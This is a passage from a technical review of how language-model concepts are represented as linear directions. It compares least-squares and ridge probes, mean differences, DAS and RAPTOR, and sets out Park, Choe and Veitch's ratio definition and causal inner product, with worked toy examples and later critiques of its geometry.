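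A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Under the formula, a small covariance would produce such a large weight, but Emneby and colleagues leave open where the covariance came from. The variance is so small that rounding error may be involved, which makes this case more extreme than Llama's.

Both experiments kept the interventions within a natural range, which limits what they show about ordinary steering, where researchers rescale a vector and choose its strength. In Llama, the variances in the table imply that a typical swap moved the activation more than 13 times as far along the ridge direction as along the least-squares one. The experiments didn't test an equally large push along the least-squares direction, which would produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

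### Choosing the penalty by its effect

Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting ridge probes with a range of penalties and keeping the one with the lowest intervention loss. Increasing the penalty λ always worsened the fit to the training data, but the intervention loss fell and then rose. In Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction as λ increased, then away from it when λ became too large.

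That rise matters for the choice between probes and mean differences. When λ is very large, the formula weights each component in proportion to its covariance with the concept, which for a two-valued concept gives the mean-difference direction. As λ grows, ridge regression therefore moves from the least-squares probe towards the mean difference, and in Llama the best direction lay between them. Emneby and colleagues didn't test a mean difference, and birth year has more than two values, so this is only indirect evidence that a well-chosen probe can do better than a mean difference.

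This could plausibly happen because chance covariance is largest for the components with the largest variance, and the mean difference doesn't rescale it. The highest-variance component in Llama had a standard deviation of about 160. Even if this component were unrelated to birth year, its covariance with birth year over 8,000 prompts would typically be about 1.8, three times that of the informative component in the illustration above. Matched pairs reduce this noise but may not remove it.

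The evidence for the recommendation comes from one language model and one concept, plus the toy transformer. The theory covers regression on numerical values, whereas most probes are logistic. It proves that least squares is prone to a particular failure, but doesn't prove that ridge regression finds the direction the model uses. Even the DAS direction left a typical error of about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention. DAS also needs a correct output for each intervention, which is easy to define for a birth year and much harder for sycophancy.

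Researchers who can measure the effects of interventions might prefer to train directions on those effects, as DAS does. According to *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), DAS did best in an earlier comparison of methods for finding features of syntax that affect the output. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic, but on held-out problems, swapping the learned coordinates produced the intended answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

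### Choosing the penalty by accuracy

Gao and colleagues' method, RAPTOR, chooses the penalty λ by accuracy on a validation set, separately for each model, layer and concept. This also made the directions more stable than those from probes with a fixed penalty, though less stable than mean differences. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the data and refitted, the typical cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed-penalty probes.

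Emneby and colleagues' two experiments suggest when this rule will work. In Llama, the spurious covariances didn't recur in new prompts, so held-out loss was lower for ridge than for least squares, and ridge was the right choice. In the hidden Markov experiment, held-out loss was lower for the probe that had no effect on the output. Held-out accuracy can expose a correlation that disappears in new data, but not one that persists without affecting the output.

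Gao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for steering on four datasets, as measured by the probe itself. Adding a vector of length α along w raises w·h + b by exactly α‖w‖, so they could calculate the α needed to bring the probe's estimate to 99.99%, even if w had no influence on the model's output.

The RAPTOR paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee good text, and also reports a language model's judgments of 300 continuations of neutral prompts about movies. RAPTOR produced the target sentiment more strongly than a method that represents each concept as a distribution over directions, with similar text quality. The comparison did not include the mean difference, so it is unclear whether the probes' higher accuracy leads to better steering.

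## Directions defined by output probability ratios

Mean differences and probe weights are both computed from activations, so researchers have to test them to learn how they affect the output. Park, Choe and Veitch instead define the steering direction for a concept by its effect on the output, as the change in the final activation that makes the concept more likely while keeping the odds of independent concepts fixed. Their paper, posted in 2023 and published in 2024, also separates three things that researchers had meant by calling a concept linear: that word pairs such as "man" and "woman" all differ in the same direction, that a linear function of the activation can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

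### Counterfactual outputs

In this framework, a concept W is a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. For the concept male ⇒ female, W is 0 for male and 1 for female. Y(0) and Y(1) are the words that would come next if W were 0 or 1 and everything else stayed the same, so the pair (Y(0), Y(1)) might be ("man", "woman") or ("king", "queen"). A list of such pairs fully specifies the concept, so defining it requires no labelled sentences.

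Two concepts are causally separable if an output exists for every combination of their values. Gender and English ⇒ French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. A steering direction for one concept should not change the concepts separable from it. It would be unreasonable to require this for inseparable concepts, because making a text French by lowering the probability of English words normally also changes the odds of English words against Russian ones.

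*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of separability for image generators. Two concepts are separable if an image divides into a part that depends only on the first concept, a part that depends only on the second, and a remainder. Sex and species don't meet this requirement, because male deer have antlers and male humans don't, and the paper's method for editing images also failed on this combination. The requirement for words is easier to meet. Sex and species count as separable because the words "man", "woman", "stag" and "doe" all exist.

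*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the framework to pairs of languages and states the condition more strictly, requiring that intervening on one concept not affect the distribution of the other. Checking this would require experiments on a model, whereas a dictionary is enough to check whether four words exist.

### A reading direction from word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch call a vector γ_W the unembedding representation of W if every counterfactual pair satisfies

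γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = αγ_W for some α > 0.

All pairs share the same direction, but the multiplier α can vary from pair to pair. Requiring α to be positive preserves the order of the concept's two values. If γ_W exists, it is unique apart from its length.

Their first theorem follows in one line from the formula for log-odds. For any final activation λ,

log [P(Y(1) | λ) / P(Y(0) | λ)] = λ·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = αλ·γ_W.

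The first equality uses that formula, and the second uses the definition of γ_W. A single dot product therefore gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king", of "woman" against "man" and of every other pair, up to the multiplier α. This makes γ_W the kind of reading direction that logistic regression is used to find, but it comes from the unembedding vectors without any training.

### The definition for pairs of prompts

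To get a steering direction, Park, Choe and Veitch turn from pairs of words to pairs of prompts. Let λ₀ and λ₁ be the final activations for two prompts. The embedding representation λ_W is a vector such that λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ_W whenever the two activations satisfy both

P(W=1 | λ₁) / P(W=1 | λ₀) > 1

and, for every concept Z that is causally separable from W,

P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀).

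Their example is the pair "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The first condition means that a female word is more likely after the "She" sentence than after the "He" sentence. For the second condition, let Z be language. If changing "He" to "She" makes female words three times as likely overall, it must make both French and English female words three times as likely. The probability of male words must also change by a factor shared by both languages.

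A toy model makes this easier to check. Keep the two-entry activations from before, with γ("king") = (1, 1) and γ("queen") = (1, −1), but replace "team" with γ("roi") = (0, 0) and γ("reine") = (0, −2). Both gender differences are then (0, −2) and both language differences are (−1, −1). Suppose that three prompts produce these activations:

| Prompt | Activation | "king" | "queen" | "roi" | "reine" |
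|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He is the monarch of England," | (2, 0.5) | 0.676 | 0.249 | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| "She is the monarch of England," | (3, −0.5) | 0.249 | 0.676 | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| "She is the monarch of France," | (2, −0.5) | 0.220 | 0.598 | 0.049 | 0.133 |

From the first prompt to the second, the total probability of a female word rises from 0.269 to 0.731, a factor of 2.72. The probabilities of "queen" and "reine" each rise by that factor, and those of "king" and "roi" each fall by it, so this pair of prompts meets both conditions. Moving from the first prompt to the third raises the total probability of a female word by the same factor, but this pair fails the second condition because "reine" becomes 6.5 times as likely and "queen" only 2.4 times. These factors differ because the country changes along with the pronoun.

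The second condition simplifies to P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀), because dividing P(W, Z | λ) by P(W | λ) gives P(Z | W, λ). Among female words, the share of probability on French words must stay the same, and likewise among male words. The two prompts have different normalisers, but these appear on both sides of the original equation and cancel.

They don't cancel in the first condition. In the earlier toy vocabulary of "king", "queen" and "team", moving the activation from (2, 0.5) to (3, 0.5) raises the probability of "queen" from 0.254 to 0.263, but only because "king" and "queen" both become more likely relative to "team". The log-odds of "queen" against "king" stay at −1. The proofs avoid this problem by restricting the condition to the words in a pair, so the probability of "queen" has to rise given that the next word is either "king" or "queen".

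Real prompts rarely meet the second condition for every separable concept. Changing "He" to "She" might also change the odds of past versus present tense, or of formal versus informal words. Park, Choe and Veitch acknowledge that suitable prompts are hard to find, and they compute λ_W from word pairs in their experiments.

### From the definition to a steering vector

A lemma connects λ_W to the reading directions. Suppose that λ₀ and λ₁ meet both conditions. By the second condition, the log-odds of "reine" against "queen" are the same at both activations. By the first theorem, those log-odds are αλ₀·γ_Z and αλ₁·γ_Z, where γ_Z is the reading direction for language. Hence (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ_Z = 0. The first condition gives (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ_W > 0 in the same way. Since λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ_W,

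λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every separable Z.

In the toy model, the activations for the two prompts about England differ by (1, −1). This vector's dot product with the gender difference (0, −2) is 2, and its dot product with the language difference (−1, −1) is 0, as the lemma requires.

The example also shows why a reading direction may be a poor choice for steering. The activations for the first and third prompts differ by (0, −1), which is a positive multiple of the reading direction for gender, so the table's third row also shows the result of steering the first prompt with that direction. This steering raises the total probability of French words from 0.076 to 0.182, while steering with (1, −1) leaves it at 0.076.

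The lemma has a converse, which matters for finding λ_W. In two dimensions, the vectors at right angles to one off-target concept's reading direction form a single line, and the requirement λ_W·γ_W > 0 picks the direction along it. LLaMA-2-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, so finding λ_W this way takes 4,095 separable concepts, whose reading directions must be linearly independent of one another and of γ_W. Nobody has compiled such a list. With 26 off-target concepts, a 4,070-dimensional space of vectors would leave all of them unchanged, and about half of those vectors would raise the target.

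The second theorem describes what happens when we add λ_W with strength c. The log-odds for an off-target pair become

α(λ + cλ_W)·γ_Z = αλ·γ_Z,

which doesn't depend on c. The log-odds for a target pair become αλ·γ_W + cαλ_W·γ_W, which rises in a straight line as c increases. Both statements hold after every prompt and at every strength, including for prompts unlike any that the researcher had in mind. This is the best argument for the ratio definition. The mean difference is optimal for a distance between activations, and a probe is optimal for prediction, but neither fact guarantees anything about the output.

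The guarantee still holds after the change of units that Yao, Li and Liu used to separate steering vectors from reading vectors. Every dot product between a change in activation and a difference of unembedding vectors stays the same, so the lemma's conditions remain true. But the angle between γ_W and γ_Z depends on the units, which is why Park, Choe and Veitch propose measuring angles with the causal inner product.

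For concepts other than the one being steered, the theorem guarantees only that the odds within matched pairs stay constant. A word outside all the pairs, such as "friend", can still gain or lose probability. The theorem also applies only to the final activation, which is why Lee and colleagues object to treating the framework as a general account of linear representation. Most probing studies test whether a linear function can recover a feature from the middle layers' representations, while Park, Choe and Veitch study how the model uses the final activation to produce the output.

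At least one experiment with ordinary steering found something like a constant shift in log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) model steering as a change in the prior log-odds of a concept, to which the examples in the prompt add evidence. They used mean differences to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards personas such as a psychopathic one. The prompts contained up to 128 examples and ended with yes-or-no questions. The additive model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the language model's probabilities at held-out steering strengths. However, the prompts within each test differed mainly in the number of examples, so this is a weaker check than one across a range of unrelated contexts. Shafran and Geva compared different contexts at middle layers and found that the effect of a single direction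 varied a great deal.

### Correlations that a probe would learn

If French text is mostly about men, a probe trained to detect gender could learn to treat French as evidence of maleness. According to Park, Choe and Veitch, the unembedding representation wouldn't include this correlation, so they suggest viewing it as an ideal version of a probe.

Whether a probe learns the correlation between gender and language depends on noise. Suppose half the texts are French and half are English, and the subject is a man in three quarters of the French texts and a woman in three quarters of the English ones. The activation has one entry for gender (+1 for male, −1 for female) and one for language (+1 for French, −1 for English). If both entries are exact, a least-squares probe for gender puts weights of 1 on gender and 0 on language. If the gender entry also contains noise with a variance of 1, the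 weights become 0.43 and 0.29, because language then helps predict gender. The mean difference between texts about men and texts about women is (2, 1) in both cases, so it includes language unless the researcher balances the prompts.

The ratio definition avoids this for two reasons. First, both words in a pair belong to the same language, so what they share cancels out in γ("queen") − γ("king"). Second, γ_W predicts the model's own odds between two words exactly, so there is no noise for a correlated feature to compensate for.

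The model can still correlate language with gender. If it has learned that French text is mostly about men, λ·γ_W will tend to be lower after French prompts, and "roi" will be more likely than "reine". This correctly reflects the model's predictions. The direction itself does not include language as long as the word pairs differ only in gender. A researcher who paired English male words with French female words would get a direction for both concepts, no matter how carefully they did the mathematics afterwards. The definition moves the risk of mixing concepts from the choice of texts to the choice of words, which is easier to inspect.

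### Two values and one word

The framework assumes that every concept has two values, but many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no counterfactual partner, although Anthropic researchers found a steering direction for it in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to features such as "is an animal". They represent these features as vectors, which have a length as well as a direction, and categories as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and corners. They tested the extension on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. It relaxes the need for counterfactual pairs but still covers only the final layer.

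This definition is harder to apply to ordered concepts with more than two values. One could break a date into contrasts such as 1920 ⇒ 1980, but these contrasts may not share a direction. When a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, for example, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

The other assumption is that the next word reveals the value of the concept. "King" reveals that the gender is male, but "friend" doesn't reveal any gender, and "pain" doesn't reveal whether the language is English or French, since it is also the French word for bread. Sentiment often depends on a whole phrase, such as "not bad", and truthfulness, Nguyen and Leng's example, depends on the whole statement. For such concepts, the theorems still hold for whatever word pairs a researcher chooses, but the pairs may not capture the concept.

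### Exact parallelism

The definition of γ_W also requires every pair to differ in exactly the same direction. Because the first theorem has no constant term and α is always positive, the log-odds of all the pairs must then have the same sign in any given context, which is unlikely in real models. For example, a model that makes "queen" more likely than "king" after "The most powerful piece in chess is the" would also have to make "woman" more likely than "man" and "actress" more likely than "actor".

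A second consequence is that, when two concepts both satisfy the definition, α must be the same for "king"/"queen" and "roi"/"reine", although Park, Choe and Veitch allow it to differ. Going from γ("king") to γ("reine") through "queen" adds α₁γ_W + β₁γ_Z, and going through "roi" adds β₂γ_Z + α₂γ_W. The totals are equal, and γ_W and γ_Z point in different directions, so α₁ = α₂ and β₁ = β₂. The four words therefore form a parallelogram, as in the toy model, and the odds of "queen" against "king" must equal the odds of "reine" against "roi" in every context. But after "Vive la", the feminine French article makes "roi" almost impossible, and it would be surprising if a model made "king" exactly as unlikely relative to "queen".

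The approach is still useful without parallelism because a weaker guarantee holds. Any vector added to the final activation shifts a given pair's log-odds equally after every prompt, and a researcher can compute the shift for thousands of pairs before generating any text. Parallelism extends the guarantee from the listed pairs to the concept as a whole. If a pair's difference is αγ_Z + e, where e is its deviation from the common direction, steering shifts its log-odds by cλ_W·e. This error grows in proportion to the steering strength, so control is only approximate when parallelism is approximate, and it becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger.

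Experiments are needed to determine how nearly parallel the differences are, because good classification doesn't show this. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of image models, stresses that a linear classifier may separate a concept's values even when counterfactual pairs share no consistent direction.

### Why word differences might be parallel

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two reasons why training might make γ("queen") − γ("king") point the same way as γ("woman") − γ("man"), even though the softmax doesn't require it.

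The setting is a simplified world in which a text reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts and each combination of values corresponds to a single next word. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The model learns one vector for each context and one for each word, and must predict the open concepts from the fixed ones.

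Their first reason is about log-odds. Suppose that the log-odds of female against male equal the same number K for every pair of words, in every context that leaves gender open. Then λ·Δ = K for all of these contexts, where Δ is the difference γ(female word) − γ(male word). A second pair with difference Δ′ also has λ·Δ′ = K, so λ·(Δ − Δ′) = 0. The two differences can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to the space that these contexts span.

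The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but it is very strict. "The nurse said that" and "The soldier said that" would have to give the same odds of "she" against "he". Jiang and colleagues recognise that real text won't satisfy the condition, and their other explanation doesn't depend on it.

This second explanation concerns contexts that do fix the gender. After a context that fixes it as female, with activation λ₁, "king" should have a probability of zero, which would require λ₁·Δ to be infinite. After a context that fixes it as male, with activation λ₀, λ₀·Δ should be minus infinity. Training can approach these targets but never reach them, so it keeps making Δ longer. In the simplified version of the problem, each pair adds

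exp(−λ₁·Δ) + exp(λ₀·Δ)

to the loss. If the context activations are fixed, this is a classification problem with two data points, and gradient descent is known to turn Δ towards the direction that separates them by the widest margin. Every pair has the same two data points, so all the differences converge on the same direction, and the cosine similarity between any two of them approaches 1.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which training adjusts the context and word vectors together. If all the vectors start with equal lengths and at right angles to each other, λ₁ − λ₀ converges to the same direction as the word differences. The steering direction and the reading direction would then be the same, without any special measure of angle.

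Both versions isolate a small part of training, with one concept and no network between the text and its activation. In less restricted simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts, with random probabilities, and trained models to predict the hidden values. The average cosine similarity for a given concept was at least 0.97 among word differences, among context differences and between the two. Since the random probabilities didn't generally meet the log-odds condition, that condition can't be the whole explanation.

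In LLaMA-2-7B the agreement was weaker, with lower cosine similarities than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues took 150 sentences in each of two languages, averaged the differences between the activations of matching translations, and compared this average with the word differences for 27 concepts. For each language pair, including French and Spanish, the average aligned better with word differences for matching concepts than with those for unrelated ones. These results reasonably support the claim that prompts and words share some structure, but give little support for an exact match.

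The assumption of one word per combination of concepts is also unrealistic. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) drops it, allowing several combinations to produce the same text and some concepts, such as a speaker's intent, to leave no trace in the words. The paper proves that if a model has learned the true distribution of text, its final activation is approximately a fixed matrix times the logarithms of the probabilities of the concept combinations, plus a constant. The approximation improves as the text reveals more about the concepts. This linear relationship with log-probabilities fits well with a definition based on ratios.

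Other researchers look for the explanation in the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives geometric structure from symmetries in how often words occur near each other. The structure remained after large changes to those frequencies, because it depends on many words at once. But frequency seems to matter for relations between particular things. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which a linear map could recover a country's capital from the country's activation, but not a company's chief executive from the company's. The difference matched how often the two names appeared together in the training data, so a concept built from rare pairs may have no common direction.

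## Estimating ratio-defined directions from word pairs

The ratio definition fixes a steering direction by its effects, but researchers still need a way to compute one. Because suitable pairs of prompts are hard to find, Park, Choe and Veitch start from word pairs. They average the differences between the pairs' unembedding vectors to get a reading direction γ_W, then convert it into a steering direction:

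λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every vocabulary entry counted once. The calculation uses only a list of word pairs and the model's unembedding matrix, with no prompts, activations or output probabilities.

### The causal inner product

The formula comes from an inner product, which determines the angles between vectors. An inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. If M is the identity matrix I, this is the ordinary dot product. Two vectors are at right angles when their inner product is zero. Park, Choe and Veitch call an inner product causal if, for any two causally separable concepts W and Z, the reading directions γ_W and γ_Z are at right angles, so that γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0.

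Given such an M, the vector Mγ_W meets both conditions for a steering direction. Its dot product with γ_Z is γ_WᵀMγ_Z, which is zero, and its dot product with γ_W is γ_WᵀMγ_W, which is positive. If enough separable concepts exist to make the steering direction unique, that direction must be Mγ_W.

Finding M directly would require the reading directions of thousands of concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch instead assume that λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary whenever W and Z are separable. For example, knowing that a word drawn uniformly at random is French should barely help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman.

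Suppose that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions. Let the columns of G be their reading directions, each scaled to length one under M. Because they are at right angles,

GᵀMG = I.

The columns of MG are the steering directions, so the assumption about random words becomes

(MG)ᵀCov(γ)(MG) = D⁻¹,

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The first equation gives MG = (Gᵀ)⁻¹ and M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Substituting into the second gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D = I, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

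Park, Choe and Veitch chose D = I for convenience and say that they have no principle for preferring it. In LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions, M has 8,390,656 free entries and the right angles impose 8,386,560 conditions, which leaves one free number per concept. For the concepts in G, the choice of D changes only the length of the steering vector, because the requirements on off-target odds already fix its direction. The choice can change the direction for a concept outside G whose reading direction mixes several concepts in G.

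The assumption about random words matters more, as the four-word toy model from the previous section illustrates. Its vocabulary contains each combination of gender and language once, so the two are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix has rows (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 1.25), and its inverse has rows (5, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the inverse by the gender difference (0, −2) gives (2, −2), which is parallel to the correct steering direction, (1, −1).

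Now suppose the vocabulary has eight entries: three with the vector of "queen", three with the vector of "roi", and one each with the vectors of "king" and "reine". French words are now mostly male. The word differences haven't changed, so (1, −1) is still correct, but the formula gives (0, −2.67), which is parallel to the reading direction. Steering with the reading direction more than doubled the probability of French words. Steering with either one adds half a unit to the log-odds of French against English for each unit it adds to the log-odds of female against male.

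### A probe for words

The ratio definition is attractive partly because it ignores correlations in text, such as French passages being mostly about men. But estimating the direction from word pairs can reintroduce correlations through the vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn from the vocabulary, and point out that these concepts may well be correlated in natural text. Their assumption about the vocabulary seems reasonable for gender and language.

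Many entries in LLaMA-2's vocabulary are word fragments with no gender, tense or language, and the covariance matrix gives a fragment such as "prin" the same weight as "king". Other entries have several uses, such as the French words "bas" and "est", which are also pieces of "basalt" and "estuary". Park, Choe and Veitch acknowledge that such overlaps add a lot of noise. A different tokenizer could change the covariance matrix, and therefore the estimated direction, even with the same word pairs.

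The formula for λ_W multiplies a difference of means by an inverse covariance matrix, as a least-squares probe for a two-valued concept does. Because it uses unembedding vectors instead of activations, λ_W is in effect a probe that classifies words.

This estimate avoids the heartbeat problem, in which weights that predicted well disturbed an unrelated signal. In that example, the researcher added the weights to the same kind of vector used to fit them. Here, the weights are applied to word vectors but added to an activation, and a logit is the dot product of a word vector and an activation. If the weights give "king" and "roi" the same score, adding the weights to an activation therefore leaves the odds between those words unchanged. Like the least-squares probe, though, the estimate is sensitive to noise, because the inverse covariance magnifies any error in γ_W along directions in which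 the word vectors barely vary.

### The tests on LLaMA-2-7B

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the method in 2023 on 27 concepts. They took 22 from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs, and added four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and uncommon synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, so some concepts had few pairs. Singular and plural nouns had 63, male and female words had 11, and pronouns and their possessives had 4.

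They first tested whether the pairs for a concept point in a common direction. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the omitted pair's difference onto it. They compared these projections with those of 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was thing ⇒ part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This is good evidence of a shared direction, but aligning better than random pairs is a much weaker condition than the exact parallelism in the theorems.

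They then computed the causal inner product between every two concepts. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions generally made sense. Ten concepts about verb forms overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with the language pairs other than French ⇒ Spanish, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns while French and Spanish have similar rules.

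Some of this overlap arises because the verb lists share some words, and it would occur even if the word vectors carried no meaning. If "accept", "accepts" and "accepting" had random vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepting" − "accept" would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both subtract the vector for "accept".

The ordinary dot product also put most separable concepts near right angles in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park, Choe and Veitch. But the causal inner product did better. It removed large overlaps between word frequency and many unrelated concepts, and revealed an overlap between English ⇒ French and French ⇒ Spanish that the ordinary dot product missed. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still separated the concepts, but the ordinary dot product did not.

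The reading test used 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. The dot product of the French ⇒ Spanish direction with the final activation was generally negative for the French contexts and positive for the Spanish ones, as the theory predicts. The male ⇒ female direction didn't distinguish the French contexts from the Spanish ones. These results support averaging word differences, but they don't test the conversion formula, because the reading direction doesn't need converting.

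To test steering, Park, Choe and Veitch had ChatGPT-4 write prompts that "king" should complete, and kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word. Adding the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed those of "King" against "king". The table shows how each token ranked after "Long live the", with a dash where it fell outside the top five. The top five were the same at strengths 0.3 and 0.4.

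| Token | Rank at strength 0 | Rank at 0.1 | Rank at 0.2 | Rank at 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "king" | 1 | 3 | 5 | – |
| "King" | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| "queen" | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Queen" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "lady" | – | – | 4 | 3 |
| "woman" | – | – | – | 4 |
| "women" | – | – | – | 5 |
| "_" | 5 | 5 | 3 | – |

The vector clearly works, but it also changes the odds of capitalisation, which steering for gender should leave alone. "Queen" ranks above "queen" at strengths 0 and 0.1 and below it from 0.2 onwards. We can't tell from the rankings how large the change in odds was.

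Results on two other prompts were less clear. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word at strength 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", the top token was "em", a fragment that begins words such as "emperor", at strength 0.2 and "queen" at 0.3.

These tests provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Since the vector enters after the last layer, it shifts the log-odds of a given pair by the same amount after all 15 prompts. Also, once M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the expression γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z describes three things at once:

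- the inner product between two reading directions;
- the covariance of λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ across the vocabulary, which Park, Choe and Veitch plotted as a separate check on their assumption;
- the average shift in the log-odds of Z's word pairs when we steer W, apart from a scaling factor.

A value near zero therefore passes all three tests, but it is important to know whether it reflects the meaning of the concepts or would occur with almost any two directions.

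### Categories and hierarchies

That question led to a dispute over how Park and colleagues extended the definition in 2025 to features such as "is an animal". Their stronger definition also requires that steering towards animals preserve the odds within the category, such as mammals against birds.

If "dog" had a larger dot product with the animal vector than "cat" did, steering towards animals would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product, b, with the vector. All other words must share a lower dot product, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues use b to set the length of each feature vector. A contrast such as plant ⇒ animal is then the animal vector minus the plant vector.

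The vectors are in a whitened space, where g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2)(γ(y) − E[γ]) replaces each unembedding vector γ(y). Whitening makes the variance equal in every direction and turns the causal inner product into the ordinary dot product. In this space, the theory predicts that the animal vector is at right angles to the mammal vector minus the animal vector. Roughly, what distinguishes mammals from other animals should be independent of what makes them animals.

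No vector is likely to satisfy the definition exactly. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 vocabulary entries and 2,048 dimensions, so requiring equal dot products imposes far more conditions than the vector has dimensions. Park and colleagues expected only an approximate fit. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each category with a form of linear discriminant analysis. This method looks for a direction whose dot products with the category's words are large on average and vary little.

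They estimated the noun vectors from 70% of each category's words and tested them on the rest. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out average also fell to about 0. The vectors therefore captured something about meaning that also applied to new words.

They also added the vectors to final activations and measured the change in log-odds over many word pairs. The table gives means and standard deviations.

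| Steering | Change in target log-odds | Off-target contrast | Change in off-target log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant ⇒ animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid ⇒ solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal ⇒ food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete ⇒ player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The average off-target change is small, but individual pairs vary. A shift of 1.2 multiplies the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile by more than three. The test probably understates the off-target changes for new words, because it used the same words from which Park and colleagues estimated the vectors, and their method minimises the spread within a category.

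### The feature-geometry critique

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles are a trivial result of whitening and high dimensions. They ran the animal analysis on five categories of unrelated words, one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and got similar pictures. Words for joy appeared at right angles to sadness, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Even random, untrained unembedding vectors produced the same geometry.

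The theoretical argument is easiest to follow when a model has at least as many dimensions as words. Whitening can then put all the word vectors at right angles, so any invented hierarchy will satisfy the theorems. Real models have far more words than dimensions, but random vectors in d dimensions are still nearly at right angles. Their typical cosine similarity is 1/√d, or about 0.022 in Gemma-2B and 0.016 in LLaMA-2-7B.

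This part of the argument is sound. If whitened word vectors have equal lengths, the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs of words is exactly 1/d, whatever the words mean. But particular pairs can still have large values, so whitening doesn't necessarily put every pair of concepts at right angles.

The plots are weaker evidence. One reader of the critique objected that the axes came from the same words that appeared in the plots, so the words were bound to line up with them. This objection applies equally to the original animal plots and the nonsense ones. Another reader suspected that ChatGPT's "random" words weren't random enough and drew tokens from Gemma's vocabulary instead. The resulting categories still formed the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), but the corners were closer to the center than those of the animal categories.

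In the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an author of the criticised paper agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised paper with several. One of these baselines supports the critics. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors, parent and child categories still produced right angles, simply because the child's words were a subset of the parent's.

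The reason takes only a few lines. Give the parent category N words whose random vectors are at right angles and have squared length s. Let p be the average over the parent's words and c the average over a child's n words. Each of the child's words contributes s to the sum in c·p, so

c·p = ns/(nN) = s/N, and p·p = Ns/N² = s/N.

Hence (c − p)·p = 0 for any subset, meaningful or not.

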